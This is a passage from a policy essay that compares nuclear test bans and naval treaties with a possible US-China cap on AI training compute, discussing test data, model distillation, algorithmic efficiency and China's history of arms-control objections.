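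The trade over bases has no direct equivalent in AI either. Distance protected Japan, so an American promise not to fortify Guam made a fleet at 60 per cent of American strength a stronger defence. An AI system can work just as well from across an ocean. Washington would have to offer Beijing some other protection, perhaps limits on how the United States used its extra compute or looser controls on chip exports.

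Kato Kanji's point about factories applies to AI chips. A limit on existing chips would not reduce either side's ability to make more, so a trailing power would have to consider who could build faster if the treaty collapsed. Kato Tomosaburo accepted the smaller fleet because he was sure Japan would lose an open race, but McGuire thinks Beijing believes it can catch up.

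## Test bans, test data and the know-how a training cap leaves in place

The naval treaties set Japan's disadvantage as an explicit ratio. A ban on nuclear tests applies the same rule to every signatory, but it still favours whichever state has already tested most. That state keeps the knowledge it gained from testing, while the other signatories may not run the experiments they would need to gain it themselves. This is a qualitative lead, meaning an advantage in knowledge, design or skill that a limit on quantity does not remove. A cap on training compute might protect the American lead in AI in the same way.

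### The treaties of 1963 and 1996

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. The United States had carried out 300 tests by the end of 1962 and China none, according to the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. About seven in ten American tests came after that, so the treaty moved American testing underground without ending it. China, which never signed, first tested in October 1964 and carried out 23 of its 45 tests in the atmosphere.

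The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" anywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that it cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors ratify it. Nine of them have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most governments still behave as if it were in force, and only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

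The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the US State Department, the five recognised nuclear powers came to understand the treaty during negotiations as a ban on any nuclear yield, however small. It still permits a lot of weapons work, including computer modelling, laboratory fusion, and experiments that squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. These examples come from a State Department list reproduced in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by a US National Research Council committee of scientists.

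### From explosions to computer codes

A modern warhead works in two stages. In the first, chemical explosives crush a plutonium core until it fissions. The energy released then compresses and ignites a second stage, which provides most of the yield. Designers model this process with large computer programs called codes. Some steps, such as the mixing of hot materials in the first instant, are too complicated to calculate exactly, so designers adjusted the codes until their predictions matched real explosions.

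In an underground nuclear test, engineers lowered the device down a deep shaft with instruments above it, which recorded radiation and other signals for an instant before the explosion vaporised them. Crews later drilled into the cavity to collect debris, because its mix of isotopes shows how much of the fuel reacted.

American tests probably produced more data each than Soviet ones. In *Don't Resume Nuclear Testing*, an article from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, a former American diplomat recalls visiting the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 1988 and seeing a shaft about three feet wide. American shafts were nine to eleven feet wide, with roughly nine to thirteen times the area for instruments.

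### Stockpile stewardship

Until 1992, American laboratories designed and built nuclear devices, exploded them to see whether they worked, and ran more tests to find out why any had failed. The National Interest's *Nuclear Test Ban* describes how they then used the accumulated data to build a method based on high-performance computing. Congress and the executive branch shifted the weapons complex from making new warheads to refurbishing old ones and assessing them without explosions, a policy called stockpile stewardship.

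Stewardship depends on comparing a warhead's margin with the uncertainty about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first stage must release 5 kilotons to ignite the second, and the codes predict 8 kilotons, give or take 1. The margin of 3 kilotons is well above the uncertainty, so the warhead should work. If ageing plutonium raises the uncertainty to 3, it equals the margin, and nobody can be confident any more. To keep the uncertainty small, the laboratories take warheads apart to look for ageing, take X-rays of mock implosions, and check the codes against old test records.

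The National Research Council judged in 2012 that the United States could keep its warheads safe and reliable without nuclear tests into the foreseeable future, provided it kept paying for the work. That work requires supercomputers, experimental facilities and people who understand the old test data, so a lead in test data lasts only as long as somebody can still use it. The congressional auditor GAO notes that many of the facilities are decades old.

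Thirty-four years after its last nuclear test, the United States is still using the results, and for more than preserving old weapons. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) from NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons complex, includes producing modified warheads and a new one, the W93, without explosive testing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) expects to certify the W87-1, which uses new materials and manufacturing methods, after carrying out two major mock implosions in spring 2025.

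### Who had tested most

The table gives the Arms Control Association's counts for the five powers that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed.

| | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests | Total | Last test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | 1996 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 | 45 | 1991 |
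| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | 1996 |

Other counts differ slightly. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* gives 1,032 American tests, and the US Energy Department's figure of 1,054 includes 24 joint tests with Britain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the totals include 27 American and 116 Soviet explosions for "peaceful" purposes, such as excavation. None of this changes the comparison with China much. The United States tested about 23 times as often as China, and the Soviet Union about 16 times as often.

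These ratios exaggerate the gap in knowledge, because each test adds less knowledge than the one before. India and Pakistan built militarily useful arsenals with a handful of tests. Suppose, for illustration, that useful knowledge grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. The United States would then know less than twice as much as China, but one more test would add about 23 times as much to China's knowledge as to that of the United States. A ban would therefore set back the trailing power much more than the leader, even if the leader were not very far ahead.

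Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, recalls hearing a Chinese weapons scientist tell colleagues in 2002 that the two superpowers wanted the CTBT in order to lock in their advantage. The scientist was speaking at the Beijing institute that helps to develop China's warheads. Some Americans defend the ban on similar grounds. The physicist Robert Rosner told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *Why a US nuclear test in Nevada would be bad* (2020), that keeping it had "fantastic tactical and strategic value" for the United States. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that American testing would resume, without making clear whether he meant explosions. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) then argued that China would gain most. The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?* quotes her on the "asymmetry in test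 data" that annoys officials in Beijing.

China, however, carried out seven tests between 1993 and 1996, after the Americans had stopped, and its designers used the last series to perfect a warhead small enough for a road-mobile missile. France also used its final tests, in 1995, to validate a sturdy design that it could later build without testing. Both countries had what they most needed before they signed the CTBT. China has since expanded its arsenal without openly testing again, which it can do because the treaty sets no limit on the number of warheads.

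The ban does restrict the design of those warheads. The National Research Council concluded that neither Russia nor China could confidently deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs it had tested without several test explosions of more than a kiloton. Other countries would probably detect those explosions. Kulacki thinks American and Chinese simulations may now be good enough to replace such tests, but nobody outside the laboratories can determine whether they are.

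Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports a senior US State Department official's claim that China held a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for others with yields of hundreds of tons. The test ban's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), recorded two very small seismic events that day, but its network reliably identifies only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. In CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, analysts found no sign of a test. If China did hold one, it may have muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The National Research Council judged that tests of a few hundred tons can help an experienced power check its codes and some untested designs, though a new strategic warhead would need bigger tests. A trailing power would have good reason to risk such tests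 because it stands to learn so much from them.

### What an AI leader would keep

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, after American companies have already trained several such models. The cap stops both sides from training more of them, but the Americans keep what they learned from theirs.

In AI, the closest equivalent to nuclear test data is the record of past training experiments. Developers predict how a large model will perform by training small ones and extrapolating, much as weapons designers extrapolate from experiments that produce no nuclear yield. A company that has trained models above the cap knows where those predictions held and where they failed. Its records also show which ideas wasted money, information that researchers seldom publish. The company has unpublished methods for preparing data and keeping long training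 runs stable, and its experienced staff know things that no one has written down.

The trained weights, the final values of a model's parameters, are even more valuable. Their owner can keep running the model after the cap takes effect, using it to write experiment code, produce training examples and grade the answers of new models. It can also distil the model, which means training another model on its outputs. Because the owner can see the model's internal workings as well as its answers, it could transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that the cap allows.

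The lead grows with daily use, because a company that runs its models on its own servers can learn from what people ask and where the answers disappoint them, as far as its privacy terms allow. Chinese developers often release open weights, which anyone can download and run. This has won them a large following, but they cannot see how a model is used on someone else's computers.

The leading power would also be better placed for a breakout, a sudden advance beyond the agreed limit. A presidential directive requires the United States to be able to resume nuclear testing within 24 to 36 months, but AI companies could start a forbidden training run as soon as they freed up enough chips. A company with records of runs above the cap would need fewer trial runs first. Unless the treaty also limited total compute, the leading power would have more chips to free up.

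### How methods and models leak

American nuclear secrets leaked too, but the government classified its test data and prosecuted people who passed it on. Commercial AI grew out of academic research, where people publish. Chan (2026), the Brookings researcher who thinks an AI arms treaty very unlikely, told a House committee on competition with China in April 2026 that American AI companies had published less of their most advanced research as computing costs rose, so less reaches China this way than before. But Chinese researchers also produce advances of their own. They accounted for as much as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and American researchers recognise the innovations in their papers.

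People take methods with them when they change jobs. Some of the researchers who trained the largest American models come from China, and one who went home could bring years of experience without copying a single file. Researchers in China could also save computing time by telling a new colleague hired from an American company which problems were worth working on. No one measures how much know-how crosses the Pacific this way, so the amount is uncertain.

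Open weights spread more visibly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on code repositories, scientific papers and patents. Developers in China and the United States build on models from both countries, though the Americans' adoption levelled off sooner. Around major American policy events, including new chip controls, developers made more copies of language-model code to work on. The average rise was 0.143 copies per repository per week for Chinese-linked code and 0.012 for American-linked code. The timing fits the idea that restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open tools but does not prove it.

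Jin and colleagues also compared open models with versions that outsiders had trained further for particular tasks. The best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals at every size, and small models improved most. A cap that applied only to the original training run would therefore not stop an open model from improving after release.

The United States now shares less in this form than it once did. Meta's Llama models used to be the standard choice, but Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken them, and Chan describes most leading American models as closed. Much of the sharing now goes from China to the United States. Airbnb's customer service agent, for instance, relies heavily on Qwen.

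### Distillation

A rival can learn from a closed model by becoming a customer. It sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Chan told the committee that Anthropic had attributed large campaigns of this kind to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar ones. The campaigns used networks of accounts to disguise who was asking. American companies have begun sharing information to stop them.

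These findings come from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse and would benefit from tighter rules against them. Tracing disguised accounts to their owners also involves some inference. But three rival companies reported the same pattern, and the method is cheap enough that it would be surprising if nobody had tried it.

Training a model on another model's answers takes little compute. Suppose a laboratory collects 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 10¹⁰ tokens, and trains a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. By the formula for training compute, that takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The strictest cap on a training run among the proposals described earlier is 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 160 times as much. One proposal also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on later training, which is still more than 16 times as much. The step that takes the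 most compute, training the model that gives the answers, has already happened in another country.

A laboratory that uses distillation needs a capable model of its own to start with, and learns mainly about the subjects it asks about. American companies can also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which is often more instructive than the answer. Chan concluded that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. A distilled model is also unlikely to overtake an original that keeps improving, but a cap that stopped the original from improving would give the distilled model time to catch up.

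### How long the lead would last

Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones in April. The Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited earlier suggest that the gap on benchmarks then shrank to about 3 per cent by October. In an older comparison, Stanford's AI Index found that open-weight models had narrowed their gap with closed ones from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent on some tests. All these figures cover only released models. An American company may have a much better unreleased model, which rivals cannot distil because they have no access to it.

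A lag of months is small for a country with perhaps a fifth to a tenth of the leader's compute. Chan attributes it to efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing rented abroad, distillation and other factors, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. Better algorithms would keep helping under a cap, because they get more capability from the same compute. If the leader's models stopped improving while these channels stayed open, then within a year or two the follower could probably match much of what the leader had released, though matching what the leader kept private would take longer.

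How much China would lose under a cap also depends on its aims. Its nuclear designers needed a warhead that fitted their missile, and once they had it they could accept the test ban. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government than about building a system that matches people at everything. If he is right, a generous cap might leave Beijing with most of what it wants. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building such a system, and the government could change its mind if one seemed within reach.

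The comparison with nuclear testing is weakest on computing. Weapons designers replaced tests with simulation, which the CTBT allows. AI developers have no equivalent, because training is itself a computation, and a cap limits it. They can extrapolate from small runs, but they can get the large model only by training it. An American company under a cap could not keep refining its largest models the way Livermore refines warheads, although it could improve them with modest further training if the treaty allowed that.

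A warhead design is of little use to a country without plutonium and a factory, but a thief can run a stolen copy of a model's weights on any sufficiently large set of suitable chips, without doing the training run. A cap would make existing models above it more valuable, because nobody could legally train more of them, and would therefore increase the reward for stealing one.

A treaty would have to decide what happens to models already trained above the cap. The test ban let countries keep their existing warheads, but if an AI treaty did the same, the leading power could go on using systems that its rival was forbidden to build. Washington would find it hard to give those models up. Even if it did, Beijing would find that hard to believe, because no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of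 a pack of cards.

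## Algorithmic efficiency and a power short of chips

A country with too few chips can partly make up for the shortage by getting more out of each one. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a better method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, effective compute doubles, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. These gains come from new model designs, cleaner data and better training after the main run.

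A cap on FLOP limits only physical compute, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer who stays under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could, in about two and a half years, train a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At threefold a year, that would take just over four years. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the cap to block the same dangerous models. Limits on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one.

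### How fast methods improve

Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 times to 60 times. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. They looked only at pre-training, the main run before any further training.

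Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods are. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This figure depends heavily on k, which could be estimated from only twelve models. Using the second Llama generation alone gives a yearly gain of about 4 times, using the third alone gives about 20, and the full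 range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of benchmarks, he identified the successive models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that score. The compute fell by a median of 16 times a year across the scores, and by about 60 times on a weighted average. One score gave a fall of about 30,000 times a year, which shows how much a few unusual models can distort the results. Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

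The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Scher's models date from 2023 to 2025, when developers were learning to get much more out of training after the main run. He also measured catch-up, which means matching what another developer has already done. A follower knows the goal is reachable and can distil the leader's models. Scher included distilled models, but Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because a larger model's compute had contributed to them.

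Newer developers also tune their models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. A commenter raised this about Scher's result, and Scher accepted it as an important limitation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on the threefold estimate now guesses that efficiency gains are about tenfold a year when all training is counted, with a range from 2 to 50. He says the evidence is too poor to support any particular number with confidence.

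### What a shortage of chips costs in time

With these rates, a shortage of compute can be expressed as a delay. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a state with a tenth of its rival's compute needs ln(10) ÷ ln(r) years before it can train what its rival can train today. The table gives this delay for the low and high estimates of the American advantage.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with a fifth of the compute | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
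| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 0.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |

The calculation assumes that the trailing power's compute stays constant and that it learns new methods as soon as its rival does. The top two rows apply to a state that has to develop its own methods, and the bottom two to one that can study the leader's finished models. The trailing power doesn't catch up in either case, because by then the leader has applied the same methods to ten times the compute.

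A compute freeze would lengthen the delay. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, a tenfold difference in compute is worth 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year from more compute and better methods together. A follower whose compute grew as fast as the leader's would therefore trail by about eight months, which is consistent with Chan's estimate of the Chinese lag. Under a freeze, the gap would stay at 0.39 points, but only the methods would improve, adding about 0.3 points a year, so the follower would need nearly 16 months to close it.

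### How much compute a new method takes

Finding better methods takes experiments, and experiments need chips, so a cap might also slow progress in methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, tested how much. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an improvement gave enough detail, he estimated the total FLOP of the paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

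Many of the experiments were small. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips. At the rate given earlier, a single H100 could repeat that work in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. Testing ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

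Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could still have developed under a cap. About half would have remained possible if each project had been limited to the FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half if each had been limited to eight H100s. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a cap, since researchers would have used compute more sparingly or run their machines for longer. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also argued that American export controls are unlikely to do so in rival states, because those states probably have enough hardware already.

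Losing half of the improvements could still matter a lot if that half were the more valuable one, and Barnett did not weight improvements by value. He counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which omits the many failures behind them and the later, larger tests that showed which ideas still worked at scale. He also left out training after the main run and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI developed in private.

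The experiments are also growing. Among projects that used a significant amount of FLOP, total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical project in 2028 would need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett expects that caps at those levels might slow progress. Even so, the conclusion about China would probably hold. Epoch AI has attributed more than a million AI chips to China, enough to run hundreds of such projects at once even if many of the chips are slower than an H100.

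### What the leader does with the same methods

Better methods help whoever has them, including the state with more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. Under the access effect, reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can do it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spender moves ahead again. The same improvement that lets a small developer match last year's best model usually lets a large one train a better model, so large developers discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

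A method that doubles both sides' efficiency changes their effective compute as doubling both sides' chips would. The ratio stays the same and the difference doubles. The wider difference matters for serving customers and running military systems, but less for the quality of the best model. In the formula Ho and colleagues use, a better method adds the same number of points for both sides, whatever their compute.

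More chips also let the leader test more ideas, but how much that helps is disputed. In Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), it depends on the size of the experiments. If small experiments are informative, researchers and compute are good substitutes, and a country with many skilled people can make up for having fewer chips. If researchers have to test ideas near the size of the largest models, extra people add almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu's data on companies' research spending are too thin to show which of these two economic models is right.

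Some methods also help more at larger scale. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reran many of the improvements on small models and, adding estimates from other research, could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at that size. Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

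Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated to 10²³. Their result also applies more to the gap between companies and universities than to the one between the United States and China. Companies in both countries already use Transformers, and most of the later changes the researchers tested gave about the same proportional gain at every size. A developer with a tenth of the compute would lose a little of the benefit of each new method, but probably not most of it. Scarcity might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer under a lasting compute limit would find methods that make ever better use of small runs.

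### What Chinese developers have done with fewer chips

Jin and colleagues found that after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models, running them more cheaply and adapting them with little extra training. The shift may have other causes, since Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to make their models cheap to run.

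DeepSeek is the best-known case. It trained V3, and the reasoning model R1 built from it, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the export rules. In its technical report, DeepSeek said V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. Many people took this as the full cost of building the model.

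The chip-hours are plausible. Chips running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 million chip-hours. The formula for training compute gives a similar figure of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. All these inputs come from DeepSeek, so the check shows only that its figures are consistent with one another.

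The dollar figure excludes earlier research and test runs, according to DeepSeek's report, and because it is a rental price for chip time, it also leaves out salaries. Most of a laboratory's compute usually goes into experiments, so the full cost must have been many times larger. V3 is still good evidence that a Chinese company can train a strong model with about a twenty-fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Alibaba's Qwen models show how quickly the compute requirement can fall. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later. The newer model used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a tenth as much, and did better on the benchmarks. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposals described earlier, would have forbidden the older model but allowed the newer one. The newer model's total excludes compute used to train any larger model that helped train it.

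### Which side a cap binds

A cap on each training run would restrict the side with more chips more than its rival. DeepSeek's run would fit under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, while an American run of 10²⁶ would not. Under the cap, better methods would improve both sides' best permitted models together. The leading power could still use its spare chips for experiments and to let its models work longer on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that compute spent on answering also improves the answers. But Barnett's figures suggest that the leading power's advantage in experiments is smaller than the ratio of chips implies.

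A freeze on total compute gives the trailing power no such relief, because better methods don't change the ratio between the two powers. At most, they can keep the delay to a year or two, which Beijing might tolerate if Chan is right about its aims.

Fast algorithmic progress makes a compute cap easier for China to accept, but it also makes the cap less useful for safety, because developers would soon be able to train dangerous models within it. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

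A research ban would take away the trailing power's main way of making up for its shortage of chips, while the leader kept the methods it already had. It would also stop the leader from using its spare chips to look for new methods. China would lose more than the United States if good ideas come from experiments that need little compute, as Barnett's list suggests, but less if they come only from experiments near the size of the largest models.

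## China's objections to limits, from the 1963 test ban to AI

Since before it had a nuclear weapon, China has rejected limits that would leave it behind. Chinese officials argued against the 1963 nuclear test ban that the states with the most arms must cut first, and that limits proposed by stronger powers mainly protect those powers' lead. Their successors make much the same argument about AI.

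### The 1963 test ban

American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963. China was then less than fifteen months from its first test, which its scientists planned to hold above ground, on a steel tower. The treaty suited governments that already had experience and money because it still allowed underground tests.

China replied on 31 July with a call for the "complete, thorough, total and resolute prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons". According to the summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, China wanted governments to start by closing all their military bases abroad, bringing home any nuclear weapons kept there, and creating nuclear-free zones in Asia and the Pacific, Central Europe, Africa and Latin America. They would also stop trading in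 nuclear weapons and the data needed to make them, and end all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

Most of these steps would have constrained the United States far more than China, which had no foreign bases and no nuclear weapons. A ban on underground tests would have bound China too, but Beijing risked little by proposing the package because there was no chance that Washington and Moscow would accept all of it. Beijing's underlying complaint was more serious. It argued that a partial ban would keep threatened countries from strengthening their defences while leaving the United States free to threaten them.

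China was also angry with the Soviet Union, which had promised to help it build a bomb but withdrew the help in 1959. According to a confidential CIA survey dated 8 August (CIA, 1963), Beijing accused Moscow of joining the imperialists in a nuclear fraud to preserve their monopoly, and Moscow called the Chinese statement "impudent". Premier Zhou Enlai had meanwhile written to every head of government to propose a world conference on abolishing nuclear weapons.

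China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. That day, its government (1964) again called the test ban a "big fraud to fool the people of the world", saying it protected three powers' nuclear monopoly and restricted everyone else. It said China would not have needed the bomb if the other nuclear states had agreed to abolish theirs. It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first and asked those states to make similar promises. Such a promise restricts how a state uses its weapons but not how many it builds, so a state with one bomb can make it as easily as a state with thousands.

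### The 1982 offer

Foreign Minister Huang Hua added numbers to the argument on 11 June 1982, in a speech to a United Nations General Assembly special session on disarmament. His proposals were China's first concrete package on nuclear disarmament, according to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection co-edited by Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Under Huang's plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and would cut every type of weapon and delivery system by half. The other nuclear states, including China, would then stop too and reduce their own arsenals on an agreed scale. He wanted strict international verification, with sanctions for violators.

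According to the United Nations (1982) record of the speech, Huang said history showed that the leader in an arms race would want to "freeze the status quo" to protect its advantage, while its rival would try to catch up. Without naming them, he described the positions of the Soviet Union, which wanted a freeze before any reductions, and the United States, which wanted reductions first. He thought both were seeking supremacy.

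Huang then asked whether strong states should cut so that weaker ones could feel safe, or whether all should cut equally and at the same time. He answered that the danger of war would fall only if the two superpowers went first. By his own account of arms races, China should have been trying to catch up, but he told the Assembly that it had neither the resources nor the need to join one. China's conduct fitted that claim for decades, as it kept a few hundred warheads when it could have built many more. A government using the argument only to buy time would probably have started building sooner.

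The superpowers have since made deeper cuts than Huang asked for. Other speakers at the 1982 session put the world's stock of warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet, at 40,000 to 50,000. The United States and Russia now have a little over 10,000 between them, a fall of at least 70 per cent, and neither has openly tested one since the early 1990s. But both still make and improve nuclear weapons, which Huang's plan would have banned, and together they have about seventeen times as many warheads as China.

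Beijing no longer asks for a 50 per cent cut. In a July 2024 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals had a "special and primary responsibility" to make "drastic and substantive reductions", which would create the conditions for everyone else to disarm. Because the paper gives no figure, Beijing can decide when Washington and Moscow have done enough.

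### Joining two treaties in the 1990s

For more than twenty years China refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it regarded as another attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly. The treaty lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, and forbids everyone else to acquire any. China's first test came a little over two years before that date. China joined in March 1992 on the same terms it had denounced, but those terms made it one of the five states allowed to have the bomb.

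The comprehensive test ban followed a similar course. China announced in October 1993 that it favoured such a treaty and went on testing while diplomats negotiated the text. After a test on 8 June 1996, China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) expressed support for a complete test ban as part of the process of abolishing nuclear weapons. China held its last test on 29 July, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty in September. The government sent the treaty to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in 1999, but China has still not ratified it.

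These dates suggest a less flattering reading of China's record, in which Beijing opposes a limit while it would hurt China and joins once China has what it needs. The moratorium announcement somewhat supports this reading. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, the government said that after more than thirty years of work China had established a "streamlined and effective nuclear self-defence force". By then China also had the warhead it wanted for its mobile missile.

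The government also said it was responding to the wishes of many non-nuclear countries, and Chinese officials have since described the test ban as a major sacrifice. Their description has some merit because the ban restricts new warhead designs. China may well have made a sacrifice and also waited until it could bear the loss.

Even so, neither treaty limits how many warheads China may have. The Chinese government ended its 1996 announcement with further demands, including that no country deploy missile defences that undermine strategic stability, and that all states negotiate a convention to abolish nuclear weapons. It had also called for abolition in 1963, before it had nuclear weapons of its own.

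### The refusal of three-way talks

The first Trump administration wanted China to join a new treaty with the United States and Russia. John Bolton, the national security adviser, complained that New START, the 2010 treaty between Washington and Moscow, left China free to build as much as it liked. Arms Control Association's *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* reports that in May 2019 Trump said he had spoken to the Chinese and "they very much would like to be a part of that deal". The Chinese foreign ministry made clear that China did not want to take part.

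In June 2020 American envoy Marshall Billingslea asked Beijing to reconsider its refusal to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. Foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying replied that China had no intention of joining and that its position was "clear and consistent", according to Xinhua's *China won't join so-called China-US-Russia arms control talks* (2020). When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna later that month, Billingslea posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them.

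Fu Cong, who ran the ministry's arms control department, gave the fullest answer on 8 July. He said it was unrealistic to expect China to join talks on reducing arsenals of such different sizes. He said China would gladly take part the next day if the Americans were "ready to come down to the Chinese level", but that everyone knew this would not happen. The Associated Press (2020) took him to mean parity among the United States, Russia and China. Fu also accused Washington of using China as an excuse not to sign a new deal with Russia.

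At the time the United States had about 6,000 warheads, including retired ones, and China had roughly 300, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. The United States would have had to cut its warheads by 95 per cent to match China. Huang's 50 per cent cut would have left it with 3,000, ten times as many as China. Fu was speaking to journalists, probably to make a point, so his remark carries less weight than a formal proposal.

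The US State Department said it welcomed Beijing's willingness to talk, and China's foreign ministry quickly corrected that statement. Spokesman Zhao Lijian accused Washington of distorting China's position and called the proposal for three-way talks a political trick, according to Global Times' *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*.

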